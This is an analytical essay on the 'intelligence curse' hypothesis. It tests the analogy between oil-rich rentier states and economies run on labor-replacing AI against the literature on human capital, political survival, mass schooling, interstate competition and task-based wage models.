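# The "Intelligence Curse": Does the Resource Curse Predict What Happens When Firms Stop Needing Workers?

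## What does the analogy claim, and where did it come from?

The "intelligence curse" is a hypothesis about how governments and companies would treat ordinary people once artificial intelligence can do nearly all paid work. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine set it out in essays in 2025. They argue that states build schools and firms pay good salaries largely because people's work brings in money. If machines bring in the money instead, in their view, most of that reason disappears, and the spending on people will tend to follow. The name plays on the "resource curse", the claim that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have worse growth, government or living standards than they otherwise would. Some oil states already need little work or tax from their own citizens, and Drago and Laine treat them as a preview of what AI could do to every state and to firms.

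### Rents and rentier states

A rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource in use. Suppose a barrel of oil costs $15 to pump and sells for $70. The other $55 is rent, because the owner would keep pumping without it. A government that owns the oil, or taxes the companies that pump it, can use that $55 to pay its soldiers and clerks without taxing its citizens' wages. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents, often paid by foreigners, and little from taxing its own people.

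People suspected that such wealth does harm long before there was an oil industry. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2013) finds the idea in Machiavelli and Montesquieu, who thought that generous natural endowments made citizens short-sighted and lazy, and in Adam Smith, who thought that hardly any venture was more ruinous than searching for new silver and gold mines. The modern theory began with scholars of the Middle East. In 1970 Hossein Mahdavy gave "rentier state" its present meaning, a state that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition in 1987, in work that scholars usually cite together with Giacomo Luciani's. Under Beblawi's definition, foreigners pay the rent, the state receives it directly, and only a few people help to generate it while the majority only distribute or use it.

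Mahdavy and Beblawi both concluded that a government with outside money has no need to raise taxes, so it answers less to its citizens and is then less likely to spend the money in ways that develop the country. Terry Lynn Karl's *The Paradox of Plenty* (1997) used this literature to explain why Venezuela did so badly after the oil shocks of the 1970s and, more briefly, why Algeria, Iran, Indonesia and Nigeria did too.

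Economists came to the subject separately. Ross traces the phrase "resource curse" to a 1993 study by Richard Auty, and much of the later debate to Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner, who reported in 1995 that countries more dependent on resource exports in 1970 grew more slowly over the next two decades. The pattern still appears in newer data. In *Is US facing resource curse?* (2026), Jeffrey Frankel reports that between 1970 and 2024, countries where fuels and minerals made up half of exports grew 0.9 percentage points a year more slowly than countries without resources.

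That figure is weaker evidence for the AI argument than it looks. Frankel lists four ways resources can slow growth. Swings in commodity prices discourage investment. A boom pushes up the currency and makes manufacturers less competitive, which economists call Dutch disease. Weak institutions can let a country use up its resource and slide into instability or civil war. And a government with oil money needs less tax revenue, so it has less reason to foster democracy or private business. Drago and Laine's argument about AI parallels only the last of these, and a single growth figure can't separate its effect from the others. Ross also distrusts measures based on exports, because a poor country exports oil that a rich one would use at home, and corruption or conflict may be the reason a country has little else to sell.

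Political scientists have mostly studied the political resource curse, the part of the claim that concerns government. It holds that oil income keeps autocracies in power and makes rulers less accountable. Ross judges the evidence that petroleum helps autocracies survive to be robust, but notes that a handful of studies call the whole curse illusory. Ross finds no consensus on the mechanism, which is a problem for anyone reasoning from oil to AI because the argument requires the same mechanism to apply to AI.

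### The essays of 2023 to 2025

The comparison with AI is older than the term "intelligence curse". *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* (Ng, 2023), a letter by the computer scientist Andrew Ng in the 14 June issue of the newsletter The Batch, described a ruler who hires foreign contractors to extract oil, spends the proceeds on security forces, and so has little incentive to see the population thrive. Ng worried that the same could happen if AI did most people's work more cheaply than they could and only a few people had access to it, especially in less democratic countries. The investor Marc Andreessen had argued that a company with a good product wants to sell it to as many people as possible, as Tesla does with its cars. Ng replied that Tesla sells cars only to people who earn enough to buy one.

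*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024), which Laine posted under a pen name on 28 December, began with capital and mentioned oil only in passing. It looked ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The essay assumed labor-replacing AI, meaning AI and robots that do nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people. Laine argued that factories, data centers and software would then matter more and people's effort less, that those who already hold power would become harder to dislodge, and that society would have less incentive to care about humans.

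Much of the essay concerned ambition. It argued that a founder with talent but no money can beat a rich incumbent today, because talent is rare and hard to judge, and talented people often can't be bought. Anyone who can pay for the chips can copy an AI that does research, so talent would no longer offer founders that way to the top. Many readers took the essay to be about money. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an early reply, summarized it as a forecast of "eternal stagnant wealth inequality". Laine later added a note saying that "capital" had always included physical capital, and that the main point was the weaker incentive to care about people.

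In January 2025, Drago set out in *The Intelligence Curse* to name Laine's phenomenon and build the evidence for it, drawing on rentier states such as oil producers. Drago put the chance of AGI within twenty years at more than 90% and predicted that the outcome would be fixed one to five years after AI that outperforms people at most economic activity became widely available. The same month, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) described a related danger in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the gradual loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over the roles people filled.

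In April the two writers merged and revised their essays into one series, Drago and Laine (2025), *The Intelligence Curse*. The revision is more careful in places. In January Drago had written that rentier states leave all but a few in abject poverty "in most cases"; in April this became "in many cases". The claim that control over AI "will be concentrated" became "will likely be concentrated". They also dropped one of the January essay's four comparisons between AI and coal or oil, that AGI would displace people as the fuel of civilization much as coal had displaced wood.

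### Three likenesses to oil

Three likenesses survived into the chapter of The Intelligence Curse that defines the term:

- AI takes immense capital to discover and harness.
- Control over it will probably rest with a few players: the labs that build the models, the states that host them, and the suppliers of chips, robots, electricity and raw materials.
- States and companies that live mostly on AI rents will not need people for revenue.

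The argument depends mainly on the claim about revenue, which is a forecast, since no government today depends on income from AI. Cost and concentration help to decide who would collect that income, but they are not enough to create a curse. Building airliners also takes enormous capital, and very few companies do it, but it doesn't lead to a similar curse because those companies need many skilled workers.

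The authors suggest checking their forecast by watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil brings in about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining brings in about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. If other countries' accounts begin to look like these, with AI companies in the place of oil companies, the authors would conclude that the curse is taking hold. They use "rentier state" loosely, though. Norway does not get most of its revenue from rents, yet they count it as a rentier state and make it their main example of one that escaped the curse.

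"The Intelligence Curse" predicts that AI will have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army and work its wells, but AI with robotics could do all of that. Oil also runs out or loses its market, which is why Saudi Arabia is trying to build other industries that depend on its citizens. AI keeps improving and does not run out, so a state funded by it would have little reason to diversify.

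Drago and Laine took their terms from rentier-state theory, but their forecast comes mostly from formal models of oil states. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who point out that these two groups of theorists make opposite predictions about welfare. Writers in the rentier-state tradition, including Beblawi, Luciani and Karl, expect oil-rich rulers to buy their people off with generous benefits. The formal models, which derive a ruler's choices mathematically from assumptions about what the ruler wants, predict neglect, because a small elite keeps the rents and has no use for a healthy or educated population. Neither group says much about firms, which appear in the AI argument alongside states.

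### The argument, premise by premise

Drago and Laine wrote essays and did not number their premises. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. States and firms invest in people largely because it pays, or because people can threaten them.
2. Labor-replacing AI removes the payoff.
3. AI also weakens the threat.
4. Institutions and norms will not hold against the changed incentives.
5. So investment in people falls, and most people lose power.

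Premise 1 contains two motives. Under the revenue motive, a state or firm invests in people because their work brings in taxes or profits. Under the power motive, a ruler looks after people because they can vote, strike, refuse orders or revolt. "Investment" here includes wages and support for the unemployed as well as human capital, meaning the skills, knowledge and health that make people more productive. A government that cares only about revenue has a clear reason to fund engineering degrees but a much weaker one to fund pensions, so losing the revenue motive might not affect all kinds of spending equally.

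Premise 2 is about the labor share, the fraction of national income paid to people for their work. If it falls far enough, governments will tax companies because there is little else to tax, and companies will earn from their AI systems what they used to earn from their staff. Some people reply that certain jobs, often teaching, are safe because customers will always want a human. Drago and Laine accept that parents would still want human teachers, but argue that the state would no longer have an economic reason to pay for the school.

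Premise 3 gets much less space in the series than the economics does, and it may matter more. Drago and Laine accept Eibl and Hertog's argument that the threat of revolt pushed several Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, into building welfare states. Oman's rulers had oil money and didn't need their subjects' taxes, but they still built clinics. So if people can still threaten a government, its treatment of them doesn't depend only on their economic usefulness. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who gives way under threat can return to repression later, and that AI would change the balance of force. They expect surveillance good enough to spot nearly every serious threat, and cheap autonomous drones that could make armed uprisings hopeless. If they are wrong about that, the oil analogy predicts welfare states like Oman's as readily as kleptocracies.

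A vote does not depend on the voter having a job, so for democracies the argument depends more on premise 4. *The Intelligence Curse* concedes that cultures, governments and institutions are slow to change, but argues that incentives still shape societies in the long run. Most of its evidence for this has nothing to do with oil. It cites the historian Ian Morris, who argues that farming pushed nearly all societies toward hierarchy and that industry later rewarded states for having educated workers and wealthy consumers. It also cites McInnes and colleagues' *Anarchy as Architect* (2024) on ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Power spread out again with iron, which was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population.

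Competition between states is supposed to have the same effect in an AI economy. A government that spent its AI taxes on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, could fall behind a rival that spent the money on more AI. The examples make it plausible that states eventually follow their incentives, but they give little idea of how long a well-run democracy could hold out, which is the main question for the people living in it.

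The conclusion, step 5, has a harsher and a milder version. In the harsher one, most people end up poor because they cannot earn even a subsistence wage and nobody steps in to support them. In the milder one, they are comfortable but powerless. Laine's December essay leaned toward the milder version, arguing that governments could fund a basic income out of AI wealth if the AI were strong enough. Drago's January essay leaned toward mass poverty. The joint series contains both versions, and its best case is a richer, more unequal and unusually static Norway where everyone lives well but hardly anyone can change anything. Figures on child deaths or schooling in oil states help test the harsher version, while figures on elections and how long autocrats stay in power help test the milder one.

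### What the authors do not claim

Drago and Laine say in their introduction that the outcome is not inevitable, and later add that an incentive for society to move in some direction does not make the move certain. The series ends with a program for avoiding the curse by averting AI catastrophes, spreading AI widely and making institutions more democratic. But they expect autocracies that have labor-replacing AI to succumb to the curse, and they think that even in democracies, institutional reform will not be stable unless technology also keeps people economically relevant.

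They also do not claim that AI would literally behave like a resource. One reader of the January essay objected that AGI might be a powerful actor with its own drives and no interest in being directed like a resource. Drago replied that the claim was about incentives similar to those of the resource curse. Narrowing the claim this way is fair, though the essay had invited the objection with a section headed "AGI looks more like a resource than a technology". A difference between oil and AI then counts against the argument only if it changes what states and firms have reason to do. Another reader named a difference that might do so. Oil sits in the ground with a roughly known value, whereas an AI company must keep spending to stay ahead of its competitors and can never simply collect rent.

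### How the idea has spread

Drago and Laine took the argument to a general audience through an opinion piece in *Time* and appearances such as Drago's on the Limitless Podcast. By September 2025 it had appeared in surveys of the field. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. One expects the first builder of superhuman AI to dominate the world, another expects humanity to lose control of such AI, and the third expects AI to replace human workers without overturning the basic structure of the economy. The paper places the intelligence curse in the third camp. This fits the argument's economics better than its politics, since Drago and Laine expect the social contract to break.

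In 2026 the comparison appeared in policy proposals, sometimes in a cruder form. *Position* (2026) argues for a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. It uses the example of rentier states to argue that governments should pass the tax before they lose the incentive to do so. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim about Oman is hard to reconcile with figures that Drago and Laine quote from Eibl and Hertog, in which child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010.

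Newspaper columnists have also used the analogy. In June, a Korean column, Kyunghyang Shinmun's *AI에 휩쓸려 구시대로 회귀?* (2026), discussed a *Foreign Policy* article in which Cullen Hendrix advises anyone curious about the future of AI to look at petrostates. A month later, a Hungarian column, Mandiner's *Gazdagság munka nélkül* (2026), compared Qatar with Norway. The columnist, who heads an economic policy workshop at the Hungarian college MCC, thinks nearly everyone may get richer in the age of AI, but notes that in Qatar, where citizens live well although few take part in production, political competition is limited and what a person may claim depends heavily on legal status.

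## Why do firms and states invest in people at all?

In Premise 1, Drago and Laine count schools and universities as investment in people, along with roads, fair courts, free speech, help for small businesses and safety nets that let people take risks.

The revenue motive and the power motive can produce the same school, so the school itself does not reveal which of them built it. A small model helps to separate them. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a state pays for a person's schooling when

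t × Δy + v ≥ c

Here t is the tax rate, Δy is the amount by which schooling raises the person's lifetime earnings, v is what the person's political support is worth to the government in dollars, and c is the cost. Let the tax rate be 0.3 and the cost $10,000.

| Gain in lifetime earnings (Δy) | Extra tax (t × Δy) | Political value (v) needed to justify the cost |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $18,000 | none |
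| $20,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| $0 | $0 | $10,000 |

Ignoring politics, the state would break even on the school at a gain of about $33,000. With a gain of $60,000, it would build the school even if the pupils could never vote or riot, but with a gain of $20,000 it would build only if their support was worth at least $4,000. If labor-replacing AI pushed the gain to zero, the state would build only if v alone covered the cost. Losing the revenue motive therefore produces the intelligence curse only if the power motive also becomes too weak to cover the cost.

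The revenue motive may already be weaker than the table suggests, because taxes on a child's future earnings arrive late. Suppose the $60,000 comes as $1,500 a year for forty years, starting a decade after the state pays for the schooling. A government that discounts the future at 3% a year should value that stream at about $26,000 today and the tax on it at less than $8,000, so the school no longer pays for itself. A minister who expects to leave office in five years has even less reason to consider this revenue.

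Firms and states also invest in people based on the returns they expect, so spending could fall before AI has replaced anyone. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Firms and individuals who expect machines to take over a task stop paying for training in it and invest in AI instead, which speeds up the automation.

Pensions offer a rough check on how strong the power motive is today. Retired people's future earnings are close to zero, yet most rich democracies spend more public money on pensions than on schools. This is partly a bargain with current workers, who accept contributions now because they expect a pension later, and probably partly a sense of obligation, which the model leaves out. But pensioners also vote in large numbers, and few governments would dare to stop supporting them once they stopped earning. So v seems to be high for at least one large group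 whose future work is worth little.

### What employers pay for

Firms do not need their employees' votes, so they invest in people almost entirely for revenue. In *Human Capital* (1964), the economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of which training they will pay for. General training, such as learning to weld or program, makes a worker more productive at many firms. Firm-specific training, such as teaching a clerk one company's stock system, helps only at the firm that provides it.

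Suppose a course costs a firm $10,000 and makes a worker $15,000 a year more productive. If other firms can use the skill too, a rival can offer the worker up to $15,000 a year more, and the first firm must match the offer or lose the worker. Either way, it doesn't get its money back. Becker concluded that in a competitive labor market workers pay for such general training themselves, often by accepting low wages while they learn. If the skill is useless elsewhere, no rival will bid for it, so the firm can keep part of the gain and is willing to pay part of the cost.

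In practice, employers pay for some general training. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke studied German apprenticeships and attributed this to the difficulty of changing jobs. If workers can't easily leave, a firm keeps some of the benefit even from skills that other employers would value. The motive is still profit, so if training no longer raised output, the firm would have no reason to pay for either kind of training.

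Firms also offer high pay and perks to keep workers who are hard to replace and whom competitors want to hire. Drago and Laine describe Silicon Valley companies that give their staff stock options, free meals at all hours, pool tables and a laundry service. The laundry service probably doesn't raise revenue by much, but it gives staff a reason to stay. A very productive worker can still get few perks if only one employer in town wants their skill.

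So employees could lose their bargaining power well before they became useless. In one of Drago and Laine's examples, an AI does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year. An employer with that option has little reason to pay a human much more for the same work, even if the human produces as much as ever. A strike doesn't help much either, because it only hurts an employer who can't replace the strikers. The claim about firms is the easier half of premise 1 to accept. How far wages would fall depends on whether people keep some tasks that AI can't do as cheaply.

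### Why industrialists backed public schools

A factory owner may want workers who can read and count, but Becker's theory implies that the owner cannot easily profit from teaching them, because they can take those skills to a rival. If the state runs the schools, everybody shares the cost.

*Das Human-Kapital* (2006), by Oded Galor and Omer Moav, builds a theory of industrial history on this shared interest. They argued that early factories needed little skill, but that later machinery earned more for its owners when educated people ran it, which gave owners a reason to support taxes for the schooling of workers' children. As evidence, they found that British members of parliament were more likely to vote for the Education Act of 1902, which extended public secondary schooling in England, if the industries in their constituencies relied heavily on skilled labor.

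The vote fits their theory, but it can't separate the two motives. A town full of skilled industry had employers who wanted trained workers. It also had skilled workers who wanted schools for their children, and many of them could vote by 1902. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of theories about why democracies arose, raises a further difficulty. Mass schooling might not pay off for decades, and the gains spread so widely that any one industrialist's share was probably small. Each manufacturer therefore had a reason to leave the lobbying to others, as with training.

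If Galor and Moav are right, AI would remove a reason to fund schools and also create opposition to funding them. Owners of machines that ran without skilled people would get nothing back from the school tax. If AI companies supplied much of the revenue, the firms paying most of the tax would also have the most reason to oppose it. In the nineteenth century, by contrast, some of the richest taxpayers could expect to gain from the schools.

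### How much is a supporter worth?

The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, with two colleagues, set out the best-known theory of the power motive in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They call the people with some formal say in choosing a leader the selectorate, and the members whose support the leader must keep to stay in office the winning coalition. That coalition is a large share of the voters in a democracy, but may be a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship.

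The cheapest way to satisfy the coalition depends on its size. If a ruler has $1 billion to spend and needs 1,000 supporters, each can have $1 million in cash, which is worth more to them than any hospital. If the ruler needs ten million supporters, each can have only $100. A clean water supply or a school system that costs the same billion may well be worth more than $100 to each of them, in which case the ruler does better by building it. People outside the coalition benefit too, although the ruler may not care about them.

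Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that most of the theory's original statistical results disappear once the analysis controls properly for democracy. If so, coalition size explains little beyond the difference between democracies and autocracies. The theory's basic arithmetic is still useful for thinking about AI. Ten million voters can still vote after AI has taken over their work, so v stays positive as long as elections are real.

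An autocrat's position is different, because soldiers, police and officials are often the people the ruler must satisfy. AI that could do their jobs would shrink this coalition, and the ruler could then pay off the remaining few in cash. So the revenue motive and the power motive are less independent in an autocracy than they appear in the model. Similarly, a general strike is a threat only while the economy needs the strikers.

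Even a strong power motive doesn't guarantee useful spending. Robinson, Torvik and Verdier (2013), in *Political foundations of the resource curse*, modeled a politician who collects no taxes and lives entirely on income from a natural resource. There are two periods with an election between them. The politician can pocket the income or spend it on hiring voters into government jobs, which raises the chance of re-election. To make the point sharply, they assume that people in those jobs produce nothing. The politician's expected income is

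p₁e − WG + Π(G) × [p₂R(e) − WG]

The first part is resource revenue before the election, p₁e, minus wages W for the G people on the public payroll. The second is the revenue left after paying wages in the next period, multiplied by Π(G), the probability that the politician is still in office. The politician keeps hiring until the wages of one more employee, paid now and probably again later, equal the extra chance of winning times the money that winning brings.

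This incentive can be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that a job costs $20,000 per period, the politician has an even chance of re-election, and office will be worth $10 billion after wages. One more employee then has an expected cost of $30,000, so hiring that person is worthwhile if it raises the chance of winning by three in a million. If office were worth $100 billion, three in ten million would be enough. Robinson and colleagues accordingly find that a lasting rise in the resource's price increases public employment, and they think a similar logic applies to dictators, who also need support.

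This is a mixed result for Drago and Laine. A government living on AI income might spend heavily on its people because keeping that income would be worth so much. But it could buy their support with pointless jobs instead of education, and it might pay less for that support than governments do today. In the model, people accept public jobs because those jobs pay better than private ones, so a person with no prospect of private work would presumably accept lower pay. The schooling formula therefore needs a qualification. Even if a person's support is worth $10,000, the state will choose schooling only if nothing cheaper secures the same support.

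### Schools built to keep order

The political scientist Agustina Paglayan has challenged the ideas that states built mass schooling mainly for skills or because poor people won the vote. In work published in 2021 on two centuries of education worldwide, Paglayan found that central governments began to regulate primary schools on average about a century before their countries first became democratic. A decade before that transition, more than two-thirds of school-age children were already attending. Democracy expanded primary schooling in countries where most children had lacked it, but these were only about a quarter of the countries that democratized. Elsewhere it tended to expand secondary schooling.

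Prussia, an early leader, does not fit the industrial explanation well. Frederick II made rural schooling compulsory in 1763, before the country had industrialized, and he had approved similar plans in 1754, after a series of peasant rebellions. He wanted village children to learn enough religion and morals that they would not steal or murder, but not to learn so much that they left for the cities to become clerks. England industrialized first but lagged behind much of Europe in primary education.

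Paglayan argues that rulers frightened by popular violence used schools to teach obedience. In 2022 Paglayan tested this with enrollment figures from 40 countries in Europe and Latin America between 1828 and 2015. After a civil war, primary enrollment rose in the long run by about 11 percentage points more than it otherwise would have, from a prewar level of around 20%. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the central government took more control of primary schools and expanded them, concentrating on the provinces that had rebelled. Paglayan examined other explanations, including industrial needs, wars with other states and a wish to buy off the rebels, and concluded that they did not explain the pattern.

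The evidence is consistent with some states having a revenue motive. Paglayan accepts that the Soviet Union in the 1930s and several East Asian states in the 1950s expanded schooling partly to supply industry with workers. Galor and Moav's English evidence also concerns a later period than Frederick's decree. It is reasonable to conclude that different states built schools for different reasons, and that many had a reason that did not depend on the pupils' future taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite Paglayan's 2022 article when they describe universal schooling as a response to the state's dependence on its citizens. That description is accurate only if "dependence" includes needing people not to rebel.

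If labor lost its value, rulers who wanted obedience would still have a reason to fund schools. In the model, v would then be the losses from unrest that schooling prevents. Enrollment might stay high even as the teaching of skills declined. Attendance is already a poor guide to skills. Across the countries Paglayan compared, the correlation between years of schooling and scores on an international mathematics test was only 0.07. Measures of pupils' skills would therefore be a better way to detect the intelligence curse than enrollment figures.

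Rulers would also weigh schools against other ways of keeping order. A ruler with the AI surveillance that Drago and Laine expect may see no need to spend ten years teaching children to respect authority. Frederick's advisers recommended schools because force could not be everywhere. It is hard to say how much of that reasoning would still apply if automated policing were cheap.

For some rulers v could be negative, because education may help people organize and demand rights. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that leaders who fear revolt and don't depend on taxes tend to restrict the public goods that help citizens coordinate. Suppose the political risk from one person's schooling is equivalent to a $5,000 loss for such a ruler. If the schooling raises that person's earnings by $60,000, the state collects $18,000 in tax, and the $13,000 left after subtracting the loss is still more than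 the cost of the school. If earnings don't rise, the ruler would not want the school even if it were free. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies that had to invest in education, which helped turn them into democracies two generations later. A ruler with labor-replacing AI could skip the investment and avoid that risk.

Rulers' fear of their people also only partly explains political rights. Von Knebel finds little correlation worldwide between a heavily armed citizenry and democracy, and gives more weight to foreign threats. European states passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments needed willing soldiers and new taxes and had to offer something in return. Ordinary people had leverage because they were useful in war. If machines replaced soldiers as well as workers, people would lose this leverage along with their economic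 leverage. Whether taxation by itself makes governments more accountable is a separate dispute.

### Can competition override good intentions?

A state might go on investing in people because its citizens and officials think it should. Drago and Laine give three reasons why states have come to care more about ordinary people over the past few centuries: moral ideas from the Enlightenment, greater wealth and better technology, and the incentive to have a free and educated population. They expect AI to increase wealth and to affect moral ideas in complicated ways. But they think it would turn the incentive against people, and that competition between states would make that incentive decisive.

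For this step, Drago and Laine borrow the model in *Anarchy as Architect*, which Morgan MacInnes and colleagues published in International Studies Quarterly (2024). They say the model assigns every possible kind of society a level of welfare and a level of competitiveness, meaning how well it fares against other states, and that only sufficiently competitive societies survive. A new technology can make people better off by creating a society with more of both. It can also do harm by creating one that is more competitive but has lower welfare, because other societies must then become more competitive to survive.

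People can end up worse off even when technology makes better societies possible. Suppose, hypothetically, that a state survives only if it is at least 80% as strong as the strongest state. At first, an open society scores 10 for strength and 8 for welfare, while a police state scores 7 and 3. The police state falls short of the required strength of 8, so it must reform or collapse. AI then raises the open society's scores to 14 and 9, but also makes possible an automated state that scores 20 for strength and 2 for welfare. The required strength rises to 16, so the open society no longer survives, even though it is stronger and has higher welfare than before.

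Drago and Laine take their historical example from the paper's account of ancient metalworking, in which scarce bronze armed a small elite and plentiful iron later armed whole populations. *Blood and Iron*, an article on the political economy blog Broadstreet, reports a statistical test of part of this story. It uses digital maps of political boundaries in the eastern Mediterranean from 1400 to 800 BCE, divides the region into cells and counts the independent states in each. Bronze needs tin, which was so rare that the main eastern source lay in what is now Afghanistan. The arrival of bronze was associated with a fall of around 50% in the number of states in an area. Where iron replaced most bronze in weapons and tools, the number more than doubled. These estimates allow for geography, climate and rival military technologies.

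The test supports the link between cheap weapons and the break-up of large states, but it gives less reason to think that the people living in them were better off. Iron also brought more fighting between states and a faster turnover of rulers, and other research on skeletons from the period found more violent injuries at sites with iron weapons. Assyria went to war more often after adopting iron and used iron weapons to build an empire. The number of states doesn't measure how well they treated their people, who can still fare badly when power is spread among many small, warring states. The great Bronze Age empires also shrank or collapsed around 1200 BCE, just as ironworking began to spread, so it is difficult to separate the effects of iron from those of the collapse.

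More recent history gives better evidence that rivalry pushes states to adopt new technology. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that, over two centuries, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states. It attributes this to leaders' fear of attack or coercion if they fell behind. This makes it plausible that governments would rush to adopt AI, but it doesn't show that they would neglect their people as a result. In the past, the same pressure often led states to invest in their people. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that wars between states predicted reforms expanding mass education. Drago and Laine argue that this connection depended on states needing capable people, and nobody has yet observed a case where that need disappeared.

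Some scholars doubt that foreign competition drives rulers to squeeze resources out of their societies. *War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* presents a model in which leaders maximize their resources regardless of foreign competition, because they also have rivals at home. It finds that foreign competition leads to centralized states only under certain conditions, and otherwise to larger but looser empires. If the model is right, the mechanism in *Anarchy as Architect* is too simple, and a treaty that ended the race between states would still leave each leader with domestic reasons to put money into AI instead of people.

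How much a state can spend on its people depends partly on how far it can fall behind its rivals and still survive. In the invented example, the open society with a strength of 14 fails because survival requires 16. If survival required only half the leader's strength, that society would survive easily and could keep its schools and pensions. Rich countries today differ greatly in how much they spend on welfare, and none has disappeared for spending too much. Conquest has also become rare. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has found that very few states have died violently since 1945, whereas many did before. A weaker state can rely on an alliance or nuclear weapons for protection. AI could change this by making the gap between leaders and laggards much wider, but the ancient examples can't confirm that prediction.

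Drago and Laine consider three ways in which AI might relieve the pressure. Abundance could make it cheap to support people, although they reply that greed and rivalry have no natural limit. One actor could dominate the world and end competition, but then nobody could correct that actor if it were corrupt. New tools for coordination could let states agree not to race. Drago and Laine hope for such tools but expect AI to replace workers first. Their reply about abundance is the least convincing, because a state that could keep everyone comfortable for a tiny fraction of its income would lose very little strength by doing so. The reply is more persuasive as a warning about power, because people living on this support would depend on others continuing to pay for it.

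Competition can also take a long time to eliminate a form of government. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that sovereign territorial states had an advantage over rival forms of organization, partly because their more orderly economies made them better able to wage war. One rival, an alliance of northern European trading towns called the Hanseatic League, held its last general assembly in 1669, long after territorial states had begun to overtake it. Drago expected the outcome for AI to be settled within five years of its widespread use. Foreign competition has seldom worked that fast, so a democracy would probably abandon its people that quickly only if its own leaders chose to.

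## Would people's work, and the taxes on it, lose their value?

Premise 2 says that labor-replacing AI removes the payoff from investing in people. Drago and Laine start with large office-based companies, whose staff form a pyramid with many juniors at the bottom and a few executives at the top. People keep getting promoted or leaving, so the company has to keep hiring at the bottom. Drago and Laine expect AI to empty this structure from the bottom up, which they call "pyramid replacement". It has six stages:

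1. AI agents start to do junior work, and the company hires fewer entry-level people.
2. Better agents arrive. Entry-level hiring stops, and hiring one level up shrinks fast.
3. The agents now work better when junior staff don't interrupt them. The company hesitates to fire people until a recession or a bad quarter gives it a reason. Then the bottom layers go, and management starts to shrink.
4. AI does almost every job in the company.
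5. Only the top executives are left, directing a very large number of AI agents.
6. Some boards decide that AI also runs the company better than the executives do, and replace them too.

Nobody loses a job in the first two stages, so the process would show up in hiring before layoffs. A company that stops hiring juniors is also betting that AI will be able to manage in ten years, when few of its staff will be ready to become managers. If AI can't, experienced staff will be scarce and expensive.

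Drago and Laine concede that regulation, unions, high costs, skeptical executives or investors, and weak competition could slow this down. Companies may also put off the layoffs if there is no recession. Senior people in some industries rely on prestige or personal relationships, which are harder to automate. Drago and Laine call the sixth stage their most speculative, because people might keep an advantage in taste, local knowledge and long-term planning.

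Pyramid replacement describes what happens inside one employer. A bank can dismiss all its analysts without making their work worthless if other employers still want it. Premise 2 depends on a stronger claim about the whole economy.

### Why a perfect substitute caps the wage

If a company can rent a machine for $50 a day that does exactly what a worker does, it won't pay the worker more than $50 a day. Working out the machine's rental price is harder, because the price also depends on what else the machine could be used for.

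*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which all work consists of small tasks of varying complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. Production needs all the tasks, so a machine that does some of them makes the others more valuable.

This simplified version uses invented numbers. A product sells for $1,000 and takes 20 different tasks to make. There are 100 workers and 900 machines, and each can do one task a day.

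| Tasks that machines can do | Products made per day | Daily wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 5 | $50 |
| 10 of 20 | 10 | $100 |
| 16 of 20 | 25 | $250 |
| 19 of 20 | 50 | $50 |
| 20 of 20 | 50 | $50 |

In the first three rows, the number of workers limits output. There are more machines than anyone can use, so they rent for nothing and the workers receive the full value of the product. (Real machines earn something because real production is less rigid than this.) As machines take over more tasks, each product needs less human work, so each worker helps make more products and wages rise.

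Wages can collapse before machines can do everything. In the fourth row, only one task still needs a person, and 50 workers can do it as fast as the machines do the rest. The other 50 have to do the same work as machines. One more worker or machine now adds a twentieth of a product, so each earns $50. The workers doing the last human task can't ask for more, because the other 50 would gladly take their place.

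More machines would raise the wage in the fourth row. With 2,900 machines, all 100 workers would be busy on the last human task, the economy would make 100 products a day, and the wage would be $1,000. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation, which makes workers less scarce, and investment in new machines, which makes them scarcer again.

In the fifth row, adding machines leaves the wage at $50 but lowers workers' share of output toward zero. With 900 machines, workers receive $5,000 of the economy's $50,000 daily output, or 10%. With 9,900 machines, they still receive $5,000, but output is $500,000, so their share is 1%. The $50 wage could still be too low to live on. Drago and Laine quote Matthew Barnett, who put the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125.

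### Does any necessary work stay out of reach?

Korinek and Suh run four scenarios. In "business as usual", machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period, but harder tasks always remain, and wages grow about as they have over the past century. In two AGI scenarios, human work has a maximum complexity, which machines reach in 20 years in one scenario and five in the other. Output grows up to ten times faster than in business as usual, but wages collapse. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large block of work, perhaps most office work, but a long tail of hard tasks remains. Wages collapse, then recover once investment catches up, just as wages in the example recovered when the number of machines rose to 2,900.

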